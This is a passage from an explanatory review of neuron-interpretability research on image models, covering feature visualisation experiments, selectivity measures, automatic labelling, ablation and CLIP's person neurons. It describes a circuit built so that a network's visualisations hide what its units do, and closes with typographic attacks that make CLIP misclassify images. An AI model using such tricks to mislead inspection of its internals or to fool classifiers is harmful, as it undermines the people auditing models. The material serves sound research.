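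This test doesn't show whether people can tell from photographs what causes the activation. A participant who believed that the curve unit responds to clocks would still choose correctly whenever one of the two photographs showed a clock. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square in one version to reduce the activation as much as possible and in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the version with the higher activation, which required knowing which part of the photograph activates the unit.

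The experiment had 323 online participants, and each saw only one type of reference. Accuracy was 60% with no references, 68% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, or with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but the results showed no sign of the special causal insight that Olah and colleagues had claimed for them.

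Both studies sampled units from many layers of InceptionV1, and many of those units respond to textures or parts of objects. A synthetic image of Spider-Man's mask is probably easier to interpret than the synthetic images for such units. However, Borowski and colleagues also tested units that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable, and participants did not do significantly better on these than on randomly chosen units.

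### Can a visualisation be unrelated to what the unit does?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with their response to photographs. One of their methods adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. It uses an existing unit F that responds to feathers, an existing unit D that responds to donuts, and a new classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that someone is optimising. The last is an easy distinction because optimisation starts from noise. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

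B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term sets B to zero and A matches the activation of the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A matches the activation of the donut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

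Their other method adds units that are inactive for all photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that optimisation produces. In a ResNet-50 network, it made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer look almost the same without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues studied an ordinary InceptionV1 network, which is more relevant to CLIP because nobody suspects OpenAI of tampering with CLIP in this way. For each class in the last layer, they compared the activations that its visualisation caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two photographs of different classes would score 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. The activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for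 a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third.

They also proved that we can't infer much about a function from its highest and lowest points alone. Suppose we know only that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and which images produce these two values. We can always guess 0.5 for a new image and be wrong by at most 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the activation from those two images guarantees a smaller error. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualisations of ordinary trained networks are usually wrong.

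Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to find hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always with other methods, such as looking at pictures from the dataset. Olah and colleagues had similarly written that the technique would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. Goh and colleagues sometimes rely on it more heavily. For example, they used it to decide that a unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat heads and cars, rather than to a shape they share, because the synthetic image showed a complete cat head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car.

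### Words written in pictures

Goh and colleagues turned English words into pictures of text, ran these through the image encoder and ranked the words by how strongly they activated a given unit. This method is quick enough to use on a whole layer. In their main CLIP model, the top five words were all geographical for 64 units, or 2.5% of the layer. After checking units with fewer geographical words in their top five, they estimated that about 4% of the units respond mainly to a region of the world.

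When researchers rank words by how strongly they activate a unit, the result depends on the word list. If a list of common English words doesn't include "Obama", the unit for him will have some other top word. Spelling can also cause errors, because some CLIP units respond to strings of letters, such as "-ing", and their activation depends roughly on how many letters differ from that string. Another unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A test of whether a unit responds to a person's name should therefore include other names that look similar.

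The pictures of words also share a white background and black letters, which activate many units regardless of the word. Goh and colleagues found that this alone could make the cosine similarity between the whole layer's activations for two words as high as 0.98. They removed the effect by subtracting the average activations over 10,000 words.

### Labelling pictures at every level of activation

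The methods so far focus on what activates a unit most, whereas a conditional-probability plot covers the whole range of activations. Cammarata and colleagues introduced it for the curve unit. They divided the range into bins and drew the same number of pictures at random from each. Without knowing the activations, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 of these pictures into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and pictures without a curve. The plot shows the share of each category in each bin.

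Goh and colleagues used the same procedure for a few CLIP units, including the Donald Trump unit, and labelled more than 1,500 pictures in all. They had to check millions of pictures to fill the most extreme bins. One of the units responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations come mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, come mainly from the ethnicity of people in the picture. The researchers would have missed this if they had looked only at the pictures that activated the unit most strongly.

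The labeller's judgement is one weak point. After looking at hundreds of pictures of curves, Nick Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether he was looking at a faint curve or an illusion. The labellers did not know the activations, but they did know the hypothesis, which influenced their choice of categories.

A subtler problem is that such a plot shows precision but not recall. Precision is the share of a unit's responses that are to the person in question, and recall is the share of the person's pictures to which the unit responds. Suppose a man appears in 1 of 100,000 pictures. At a low threshold, his unit responds to 80% of his pictures and 0.01% of all others. At a high threshold, it responds to 30% of his pictures and 0.00001% of the others. In a dataset of 10 million pictures, 100 of which show him, this gives:

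| Threshold | His pictures above it | Other pictures above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% | 80% |
| High | 30 | about 1 | 97% | 30% |

The same unit looks like an almost perfect detector at the high threshold and a poor one at the low threshold. A plot with equal numbers of pictures per bin would show that nearly all the strongest activations come from pictures of the named person, but it would not reveal that most pictures of him fall in the lower bins, because other pictures far outnumber them there.

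Cammarata and colleagues did not give recall for the curve unit because, they explained, the many pictures with little or no activation would dominate the figure, along with any labelling errors among them. They suggested weighting each response by its strength instead, since strong activations have more influence on later layers. In the example, if the 31 responses above the high threshold average 30 and the other 1,049 average 1, the man's pictures account for 30 × 30 + 50 × 1 = 950 of a total activation of 1,979. That is 48% of the activation, although his pictures make up 7% of the responses. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve unit's activation.

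Researchers can also estimate recall by choosing a person first and then testing the unit on photographs of them. Goh and colleagues searched the internet for photographs of particular people and measured how strongly each set activated the Trump unit. The result depends on the search engine, which tends to return clear, typical photographs.

### Scores for selectivity

Labelling thousands of units by hand takes too long, so researchers often use a formula to measure how selective each unit is. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several selectivity measures to many units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that the results differed between measures. Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in the dispute over the human recordings, co-wrote the paper.

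Two popular measures gave misleadingly high values. One is precision among the pictures that activate a unit most, which has the weakness that the table illustrates. The other compares the unit's mean activation for its preferred class, μ₁, with its mean for all other pictures, μ₂:

s = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and a unit's activation is always either 0 or 10. It is 10 for half of the pictures in the preferred class and for 1% of the pictures in the other classes. The mean activations are then 5 and 0.1, so s is 4.9/5.1 ≈ 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the unit doesn't respond to half of the pictures in its class, and because the other 999 classes contain so many more pictures, only about 5% of its responses are to the preferred class. Gale and colleagues found this pattern in the real network, where even the most selective units were poor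 object detectors because they failed to respond to many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both.

How good a detector a unit appears to be depends on the classes used as the standard. A unit that responds perfectly to fur would look like a bad detector of any one breed of dog. Similarly, a Spider-Man unit that also responds to spiders may be a poor detector of the character but a good detector of a broader theme.

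Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, used entropy to measure how selective 24,576 units in a CLIP vision transformer were. They showed the model 500 artificial pictures of coloured shapes and, for each unit, took the 30 that activated it most. They then counted how often each of 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions) occurred in those 30 pictures. If aᵢ is feature i's share of these occurrences, the entropy is −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ. Entropy is low when a few features dominate, so they treated the units with the lowest entropy as the most selective.

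Many of these units responded to several features. One preferred circles and squares as well as pink and red. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues regard this as evidence of superposition, but such units also score better on the measure they used. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position. If each picture contains one object and a unit responds to circles of any colour in any position, circles make up only a third of the feature occurrences and the entropy is about 3.2 bits. A unit that responds only to pink circles has an entropy of about 2.4 bits, so it counts as more selective. Similarly, a unit that responds to Anna only in a red dress would score better than one that responds to Anna whatever she is wearing.

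### Automatic labels

Other methods try to describe each unit in words. *Network Dissection*, an early example from 2017, uses a fixed list of concepts. In the version that Feucht and Bau describe, a segmentation model marks where each concept appears in a picture, and the researchers compare these regions with those where the unit's activation is in its top 1%. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a tree covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5.

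*CLIP-Dissect* removed the need for marked regions by using CLIP to match pictures with words. MILAN uses a model to write captions for the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, and MAIA uses a vision-language model as an agent that proposes hypotheses about a unit. All three have the same problem as the clocks example if they rely mainly on those top pictures.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by also using pictures that should have activated the unit but did not. For each of a unit's 30 top pictures, they find the most similar picture, as judged by CLIP, whose activation is below the unit's average. If p and n are the CLIP vectors of the two pictures, both of length 1, they calculate

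v = p − γ (p · n) n,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this removes everything in p that points in the direction of n. They average v over the 30 pairs, with more weight for stronger activations, and choose the label whose CLIP vector fits the average best.

Suppose a unit responds to cardboard boxes, but most of its top pictures show cats in boxes. Let (1, 0) be the vector for "box" and (0, 1) the vector for "cat". A top picture might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), which gives "cat" a score of 0.8 and "box" a score of 0.6. If the paired picture shows a cat without a box, n is (0, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0). The score for "cat" falls to 0 while "box" stays at 0.6, so "box" becomes the better label.

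Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by having an image generator draw each one. They then measured the unit's average activation for the drawings as a percentage of its highest activation for any picture in the dataset. For ResNet-50 units, the figure was 34.4% with their method, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens, the method they built on. Their method had a similar advantage for features from sparse autoencoders, which a later section explains. A competing method, Linear Explanations, did better on another test, which measures how well a label predicts activations across the whole range.

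The method corrected one feature's label from "spider" to "spider web", but it also changed a correct label, "elephant", to "elephant tree". The paired pictures for the elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat, so the calculation removed much of what elephants share with other animals. Setting γ to 0.5 gave the label "African elephant".

For person neurons, the best paired pictures would show people who look like the supposed subject or appear in the same settings. The basic vocabulary in these experiments was ImageNet categories, which are mostly kinds of things rather than individuals, so the scores don't measure how well the method would identify a unit for one politician. Using CLIP to label its own units is also somewhat circular, because if CLIP closely associates two people, the labelling model may confuse them in the same way as the unit.

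### Switching units off and on

Even a correct label doesn't show that the network uses the unit, so researchers also switch the unit off and measure what changes, which is called ablation. In the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, we can calculate the effect with the simplified formula from the first section, where each unit adds its activation times a weight to a caption's score. Suppose a photograph of Anna gets 12 points with a caption that names her and 11 with one that names Ben, and both text vectors have the same length. If Anna's unit contributes 3 points to her caption and none to Ben's, switching it off leaves 9 against 11, and CLIP chooses Ben's caption. If it contributes only half a point to hers, CLIP still chooses Anna's caption, by 11.5 to 11. Measuring only accuracy would miss this smaller effect, so it is better to measure the change in the scores.

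Researchers can also force a unit to be active. Goh and colleagues did this to check their account of how CLIP represents emotions. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the unit they thought was most important for an emotion, and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word went up.

The effect of switching a unit on or off can depend on the rest of the picture. Feucht and Bau describe experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 units for trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. Activating units for doors at a chosen spot made the network draw a door there, but not if the spot was in the sky.

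Researchers disagree about whether units with a clear meaning matter more than others. Borowski and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues (2018) as suggesting that easily understandable units are less important to a network. But Feucht and Bau report that in the scene classifier with the snow unit, the more interpretable units were more important for classification. Borowski and colleagues also cite Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who argued more broadly that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

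Researchers can test whether a person neuron matters by switching it off, but the change in overall accuracy is a poor measure of its importance. If a man appears in 1 of 100,000 test pictures and the network can recognise him only through his unit, switching it off lowers accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, provided that this affects nobody else. The network would no longer recognise him, but researchers would notice only if they tested it on pictures of him.

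## The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons in CLIP

Goh and colleagues published their study in the online journal *Distill* in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. They examined four versions of the model, all with convolutional image encoders, and concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had scaled up fourfold. The person neurons are in its last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 units. The only later step is an attention layer that combines the positions in the image into a single vector.

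### Spider-Man, spiders and the word "spider"

Goh and colleagues compare unit 244 of this layer with the Halle Berry cell. The unit responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, photographs of real spiders, comics, spider-themed icons, and the word "spider", among other things.

The Spider-Man neuron, unit 244, is less like the Halle Berry neuron than this comparison suggests. The letters "Halle Berry" refer to one woman and look nothing like her, whereas "spider" is the name of an animal, and Spider-Man wears a picture of that animal on his chest. A unit for spiders in any form might therefore respond to both the costume and the word without representing the character. Unit 244 also responds to Spider-Man's alter ego, Peter Parker, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics, which is evidence against this explanation. But its response to villains is equally strong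 evidence against a unit for Spider-Man alone. The unit seems to represent spiders, Spider-Man and his fictional world.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, a co-author of the study, said the unit responds to the written name "Spider-Man". This adds little evidence that the unit responds to the character, since the name contains the word "spider". "Peter Parker" would be a better test, but Goh and colleagues report the response to Parker without separating his written name from his face.

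Goh and colleagues also describe "conjoined" units, in which two subjects overlap superficially in one form and then each extend to other forms. One such unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These units might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the two subjects apart, or they might save space, or they might be a coincidence. Unit 244 isn't among the examples Goh and colleagues list, but it fits the description quite well because spiders and the superhero share a word and an emblem.

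### Jesus, Hitler and the cast of *Friends*

The other person neurons also respond to a wide range of inputs. One responds to paintings of Jesus, his written name, crosses and crowns of thorns, and its feature visualisation shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. Another responds to Hitler's face and body, Nazi symbols, documents from the period, and loosely related things such as German food. Goh and colleagues also mention a Lady Gaga neuron but do not describe it in detail.

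Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP. The closest was a unit for the television show *Friends*, which responds to her. This may match the human recordings more closely than it seems, because the original Aniston cell later turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well. CLIP also has a Star Wars neuron, which Goh and colleagues compare with the human cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

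Goh and colleagues surveyed the layer and sorted units by hand into families, including people, fictional universes and brands. The borders between these families depend partly on labelling. The "Spider-Man neuron" also responds to Spider-Man's enemies, so it could just as well go under fictional universes. It is probably easier to remember by his name because he is its most recognisable subject.

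### The Trump neuron from its strongest to its weakest responses

Goh and colleagues studied the Trump neuron most closely. It responds to pictures of Donald Trump in many settings, including caricatures and effigies, and to his slogans and symbols, such as "The Wall" and "Make America Great Again" hats. Nick Cammarata categorized about 650 pictures from across the neuron's range of activations. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

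The activations of CLIP units have much longer tails than a bell curve, under which practically no picture would reach 30 standard deviations. Such pictures must still be rare, because in any distribution at most 1/k² of the values can lie more than k standard deviations from the average. If the average is close to zero, at most 1 picture in 900 can be above 30, so the finding of more than 90% describes at most about the top 0.1% of pictures.

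It may also slightly overstate how selective the unit is within that top 0.1%, because the labelled sample gave every interval of activation equal weight. Suppose that 85% of the pictures between 30 and 35 are related to Trump, 95% of those between 35 and 40, and all of those between 40 and 45. The average over the three intervals is 93%. But if each interval contains only a fifth as many pictures as the one below it, the true share above 30 is

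(25 × 85% + 5 × 95% + 1 × 100%) / 31 ≈ 87%.

This correction is small, and the unit would still be highly selective at the top of its range. The plot also shows precision but not recall, which is a larger gap in the evidence because we can't tell how many pictures of Trump fall below 30.

The unit has negative activations for the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. The category for black and gay rights contained only four of the 650 pictures. Goh and colleagues were surprised by the result, so they searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each phrase. Most had activations of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. General symbols had weaker effects. A picture of several black teenagers with raised fists reached only −2.5, while rainbow flags and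 photographs of King were consistently at −4 or below. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but they are better evidence than the original four because the researchers chose them before they knew the activations.

The meaning of the negative values is less clear. Goh and colleagues suggest that units tend to be most inhibited by things that are, in a very abstract sense, the opposite of what they respond to. This is plausible for civil rights symbols, but Fortnite isn't the opposite of Trump in any obvious way. The negative values also come from before the ReLU step, which sets them all to zero, so −6 and −1 have the same effect on the next layer. But if a picture contains both a Trump hat and a rainbow flag, the flag's negative contribution may cancel part of the hat's positive one.

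### Eleven speakers at a microphone

While labelling the pictures, Cammarata noticed that the Trump neuron responded more strongly to some people than to others. The researchers therefore compared eleven people: Trump, Mike Pence, Steve Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz, Barack Obama, Hitler, Steve Jobs, Jeff Bezos, Martin Luther King Jr. and Nelson Mandela. They searched Google Images for each name followed by "giving a speech at a microphone" and removed photographs that did not show the person's face clearly. They then ran the rest through CLIP and calculated the neuron's median activation for each person.

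Trump's photographs activated the unit most, and those of Pence, his vice president, and Bannon, his former strategist, activated it more weakly. Using the same search phrase for everyone keeps the setting roughly constant, so a unit that simply responded to people at microphones would have similar medians for all eleven. Goh and colleagues were struck by how well the responses matched their intuitions about how closely each person is associated with Trump.

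The search phrase doesn't control for what else is in the picture. Pence often spoke at lecterns with Trump's name on them, in front of crowds with Trump signs and hats, and the unit responds to all of these. Some or all of its response to Pence could come from this campaign material. Goh and colleagues filtered the photographs for clear faces, but they don't mention removing pictures with campaign material. Cropping every photograph to the face would have shown how much of the response was to Pence himself.

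A similar problem affects the photographs of King, which are mostly in black and white and decades older than those of Trump. But the age of the photographs can't fully explain the negative responses, since rainbow flags also produce them.

The choice of people also limits the comparison. Almost all of them are politicians, activists or business leaders, and none is an obvious lookalike for Trump, so we don't know how the unit responds to an unknown man with similar hair, a dark suit and a long red tie. If the unit responded to him as strongly as to Trump, that would suggest it relies on a typical appearance rather than on anything specific to Trump.

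### How typical are these units?

The person neurons are hand-picked examples from a layer of 2,560 units, so they don't show what an ordinary unit is like. To find out, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units. They classified 38 (76%) as interpretable and nine (18%) as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, though they could interpret those things separately. They could not yet make sense of the other three (6%). The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, or about 1,640 to 2,250 units in the whole layer.

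This interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for the possibility that the researchers were too quick to call units interpretable. The human experiments on feature visualisation suggest that people can understand a unit less well than they think. Goh and colleagues also had the impression that single units are easier to interpret than random directions in the layer (random weighted combinations of units), but they didn't measure this. If they are right, the units themselves matter to how CLIP organises information.

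The sample also doesn't show how common person neurons are. Goh and colleagues estimated the share of units for geographical regions but not the share for people, and 50 units would be too few to estimate it. If 1% of the layer, about 26 units, were person neurons, a random sample of 50 would contain none 60% of the time.

Automatic labelling can cover more units, but it can identify person neurons only if the labels are specific enough. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) used a language model to help explain the first 512 of the 2,048 units in the last layer of a smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50. Taking units in order avoids the bias of choosing interesting ones. MILAN, an older captioning method, had labelled 168 of the 512 as "text" and more than 50 as "people". Either label could easily include a neuron for one politician. The newer method often identified the specific word that activated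 a unit, or a subject that the words had in common, such as video games. Counting person neurons would require labels this specific and a vocabulary that includes the names of individuals.

Other researchers can at least check the original examples, because OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 along with feature visualisations and top-activating pictures for every unit, including those that did not appear in the article.

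### Who gets a neuron?

Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They describe which people get a neuron as partly random, but apparently correlated with how often someone appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, during Trump's presidency. Goh and colleagues suggest that there would probably have been a Hillary Clinton neuron too if the data had been collected in 2016. In the model they studied, some units respond weakly to her, but more strongly to other things.

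Olah recalled the results slightly differently in a later interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), saying that some models had an Obama neuron and some a Clinton neuron, but all had a Trump neuron. OpenAI trained all of these models on the same kind of captioned pictures from the same period, so they were not very independent, although the Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing 'Trump neurons'* (2024) reported the result as a discovery about independent models. Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier variant that learned to generate captions instead of matching them with pictures, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that the neurons don't depend on the exact training objective, but it doesn't show that a model trained on other data would also have a Trump neuron.

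Four models are also too few to show that Trump is a special case. If 20 very famous people each had a 50% chance of getting a neuron in any given model, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting one in all four, so we should expect about 1.25 of them to do so by luck alone. The fact that only Trump had one in all four is therefore weak evidence that his prominence in 2019 made the difference, though that explanation is plausible.

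The units for regions suggest that prevalence isn't the only factor. Every model had an Australia neuron, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom, which surely appears in many English captions. Goh and colleagues guess that whether a region gets its own neuron varies more when it fits into a natural larger category. When a model has no UK neuron, a Europe neuron seems to cover the country instead, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent. The same could be true of people. Aniston was in the cast of *Friends*, and the neuron for that show may make a separate one for her less useful. Trump may be harder to fit into a larger group, although a neuron for Republican politicians in general is also conceivable.

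A more direct test would be to train several CLIP models on a public dataset, count how many captions mention each of a few hundred people, and check whether the people mentioned most are the ones who get neurons. How strongly the public reacts to each person would be harder to measure, and hard to separate from caption counts, because people who provoke strong reactions also tend to appear in more captions.

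### A topic with a person at its peak, or a grandmother cell?

Goh and colleagues compare these units to topic features in word embeddings rather than to grandmother cells. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. A topic feature has a high value for all words about a certain subject, for example "goal", "referee" and "stadium". On this view, a person neuron is a visual version of a topic feature. They describe the Trump neuron's responses as a landscape of associations in which Trump is the tallest peak. They also avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units.

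The grandmother-cell hypothesis combines two claims, and only the first, that the unit responds to a single concept, can be checked against these data. In a strict version of this claim, every input that contains the concept activates the unit more strongly than every input that does not. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work on recurrent networks trained to model human short-term memory, in which some units were perfectly selective in this sense for a particular letter or word.

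The person neurons in CLIP almost certainly fail this test. To pass, the Trump neuron would have to respond more strongly to every photograph of Trump, however faint, than to any picture of a red hat with his slogan. Unit 244 fails as a neuron for Spider-Man because it also responds to spiders.

The Trump neuron's weaker responses still affect the next layer in CLIP, which applies no threshold. A moderate activation for Pence enters the calculation in the same way as a strong one for Trump, only with a smaller value. Most of the human cells, by contrast, respond to a person in an almost binary way, and studies of them usually ignored anything below five standard deviations. A defender of grandmother cells could argue for ignoring weak responses in CLIP too. With a cutoff of 30 standard deviations, the Trump neuron would look almost like a detector for Trump and his symbols. The two scales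 aren't equivalent, though, because the one for human cells is based on a cell's firing before the pictures appear and the one for CLIP on a unit's activations over a whole dataset.

The other defence, also used for the human cells, is to define "concept" more broadly. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) observes that grandmother cells exist if a concept is any pattern of input that evokes a selective response from a group of cells. But by that definition, even a CLIP unit that responds to both actors and velociraptors represents a concept.

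The topic reading fits the data better. It explains why the Hitler neuron responds to German food and why the Trump neuron responds to Pence, assuming that signs in the photographs did not cause these responses. But Goh and colleagues judged by intuition how closely people are connected with Trump, after seeing the responses, and did not test the reading against an independent measure of association. The reading would be more convincing if the activations matched, say, the number of captions that mention both people. It could also fit most results, since almost any two public figures have some connection.

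Nobody has tested the second claim, that the unit alone represents the person, on these neurons. Goh and colleagues do not report switching off a person neuron. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a unit associated with a concept need not play that concept's role in the network's prediction, and presents this as its most serious objection to treating units as concepts.

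Switching off the Trump neuron would be a fairly simple way to test whether CLIP needs it to identify Trump, because only one layer separates it from the output. If CLIP still matched photographs of Trump with captions that name him, other units would have to carry enough information to identify him. If it instead matched them with captions that name Pence, or just say "a politician", the neuron would be closer to a grandmother cell in this respect than its broad range of responses suggests.

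In Feucht and Bau's discussion of the study, Sheridan Feucht questions whether CLIP should be compared with the brain at all, partly because CLIP's training requires abstract features anyway. She finds it surprising that some of these features are concentrated in one unit, but notes that the human findings are contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, later came to doubt this line of work.

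### Are there person neurons in transformer versions of CLIP?

All of these examples come from convolutional encoders. OpenAI also trained versions of CLIP with vision transformers, and Google later developed SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. No published study appears to have reported a person neuron in a transformer-based CLIP or SigLIP model.

The most thorough study of single units in these encoders is *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024). A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each one by a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between patches, and an MLP, which processes each patch separately. The study examines units in the MLPs. When a unit is active on a patch, it adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation, to that patch's vector.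 The model's output comes from an extra vector called the class token, so a unit influences the output mainly through later attention layers that copy information from the patches to this token.

Gandelsman and colleagues calculated this influence, which they call the second-order effect. For a single later attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, it is

(Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ) · P V w.

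Here pᵢ is the unit's activation on patch i, aᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch, V is the head's weight matrix and P maps the result into the space shared with captions. The full effect is the sum over all later heads. If a unit has an activation of 5 on a patch with a face and 0 elsewhere, and the head gives that patch a weight of 0.4, the contribution is 2PVw. Because this vector is in the shared space, the researchers could describe it with a small set of texts whose vectors add up to roughly the same direction.

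In a 12-layer model, each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, so the units were quite selective, but they were often polysemantic. The best descriptions for one unit included a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit, a caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand, and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. When the researchers used single words instead, the same unit's list included "yacht" and "cabriolet".

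These results don't rule out person neurons, because the images and texts were poorly suited to finding them. The images came from ImageNet, whose categories are kinds of things rather than individuals, and the texts were either common English words or descriptions of those categories. If a unit responded most strongly to one celebrity, this method might describe it as a unit for suits and limousines.

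The study also suggests that ablation would be harder to interpret in a transformer. Many units encode the same concept, so if researchers switch off one, the others can compensate. Accuracy on ImageNet was still 52.3% when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a whole layer's activations with their averages. It was 29.6% when they replaced only the layer's second-order effects with averages, so that later layers could not compensate. Switching off a Trump neuron in such a model might therefore change little, even if the unit normally helps to identify him.

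Other studies of transformer encoders also did not look for units that respond to particular people. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested thousands of units, but only with pictures of coloured shapes. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in several vision transformers and found about 309 units per layer in CLIP with sufficiently reliable labels, but it studied general concepts rather than individuals. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites 2022 work by Ghiasi and colleagues that found CLIP features for death and music, which respond to pictures with no visual similarity. These features make it plausible that some units also respond to a particular person in several forms. To find out, researchers would have to run photographs, drawings and written names of several hundred people through the encoder and look for units that respond to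 one person in all three forms.

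## Whether a written name and a face reach the same units

CLIP can connect a name with a face in two ways, both called "multimodal". First, a unit in the image encoder can respond both to a person's face and to their name written in a picture, such as on a campaign sign. Second, the text encoder can give the name, typed as a caption, a vector similar to that of a photograph of the person. Goh and colleagues studied the first. They regarded the second as an expected result of training, though perhaps analogous to a human neuron's response to a spoken name.

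The analogy with the spoken name is loose. A single human cell responded to both Oprah Winfrey's face and the sound of her name, whereas CLIP's two encoders have no units in common. A typed name goes only to the text encoder, so a name must appear in a picture to activate the Spider-Man neuron or any other unit in the image encoder, including those that respond to faces.

### Does the image encoder read for meaning?

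A unit might respond to a picture of a name because the encoder has learned whose name it is, or only because the name contains certain letters. To see how CLIP groups written words, Goh and colleagues represented each word by the image encoder's activations for a picture of it, minus the average over many words. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those of "xbox" include "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Sony". These words have few letters in common, so the encoder must have learned something about what they mean.

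However, spelling also affects which words are close together in CLIP. The neighbours of "France" include "Paris" but also "Francis" and "Pairs", and those of "xbox" include "Lightbox". In an older set of word vectors learned from text alone, the neighbours of "France" were mostly other European countries. Sums such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" worked in some cases for pictures of words, but only after the researchers masked the units that respond to spelling, such as the one for "-ing". They suspect that these units help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read.

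Translation is a stricter test because it can change every letter of a word and keep the meaning. One unit for positive words responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to "Congratulations", "Felicidades" and the Indonesian "Selamat". This is somewhat surprising because OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. But Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing did activate the units for the matching regions, but that only requires recognising the script.

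Translation is less useful for testing whether a neuron responds to the meaning of a person's name or its spelling, because a name usually keeps most of its letters in translation. If the Trump neuron responded to the written words "45th president", that would be better evidence that it responds to meaning than a response to "Trump" would be. The neuron would probably not respond to his name in Chinese characters, even if it responds to the English name because of whom it refers to.

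### Typographic attacks

If a written word activates the same units as the thing it names, writing the word on something else should make CLIP misclassify it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this, and the researchers called the result a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP gave a picture of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua. After the researchers wrote "pizza" on the picture eight times, that probability fell to 1.5%, and the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7%. OpenAI reported that even photographs of handwritten words can often make the model misclassify an image.

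To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues placed eight copies of a text at fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They classified the pictures with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations, which had been correct on 74.2% of them before the attack. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the top class, and excluded pictures that the probe had already put in that class.

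| Target class | Text on the picture | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

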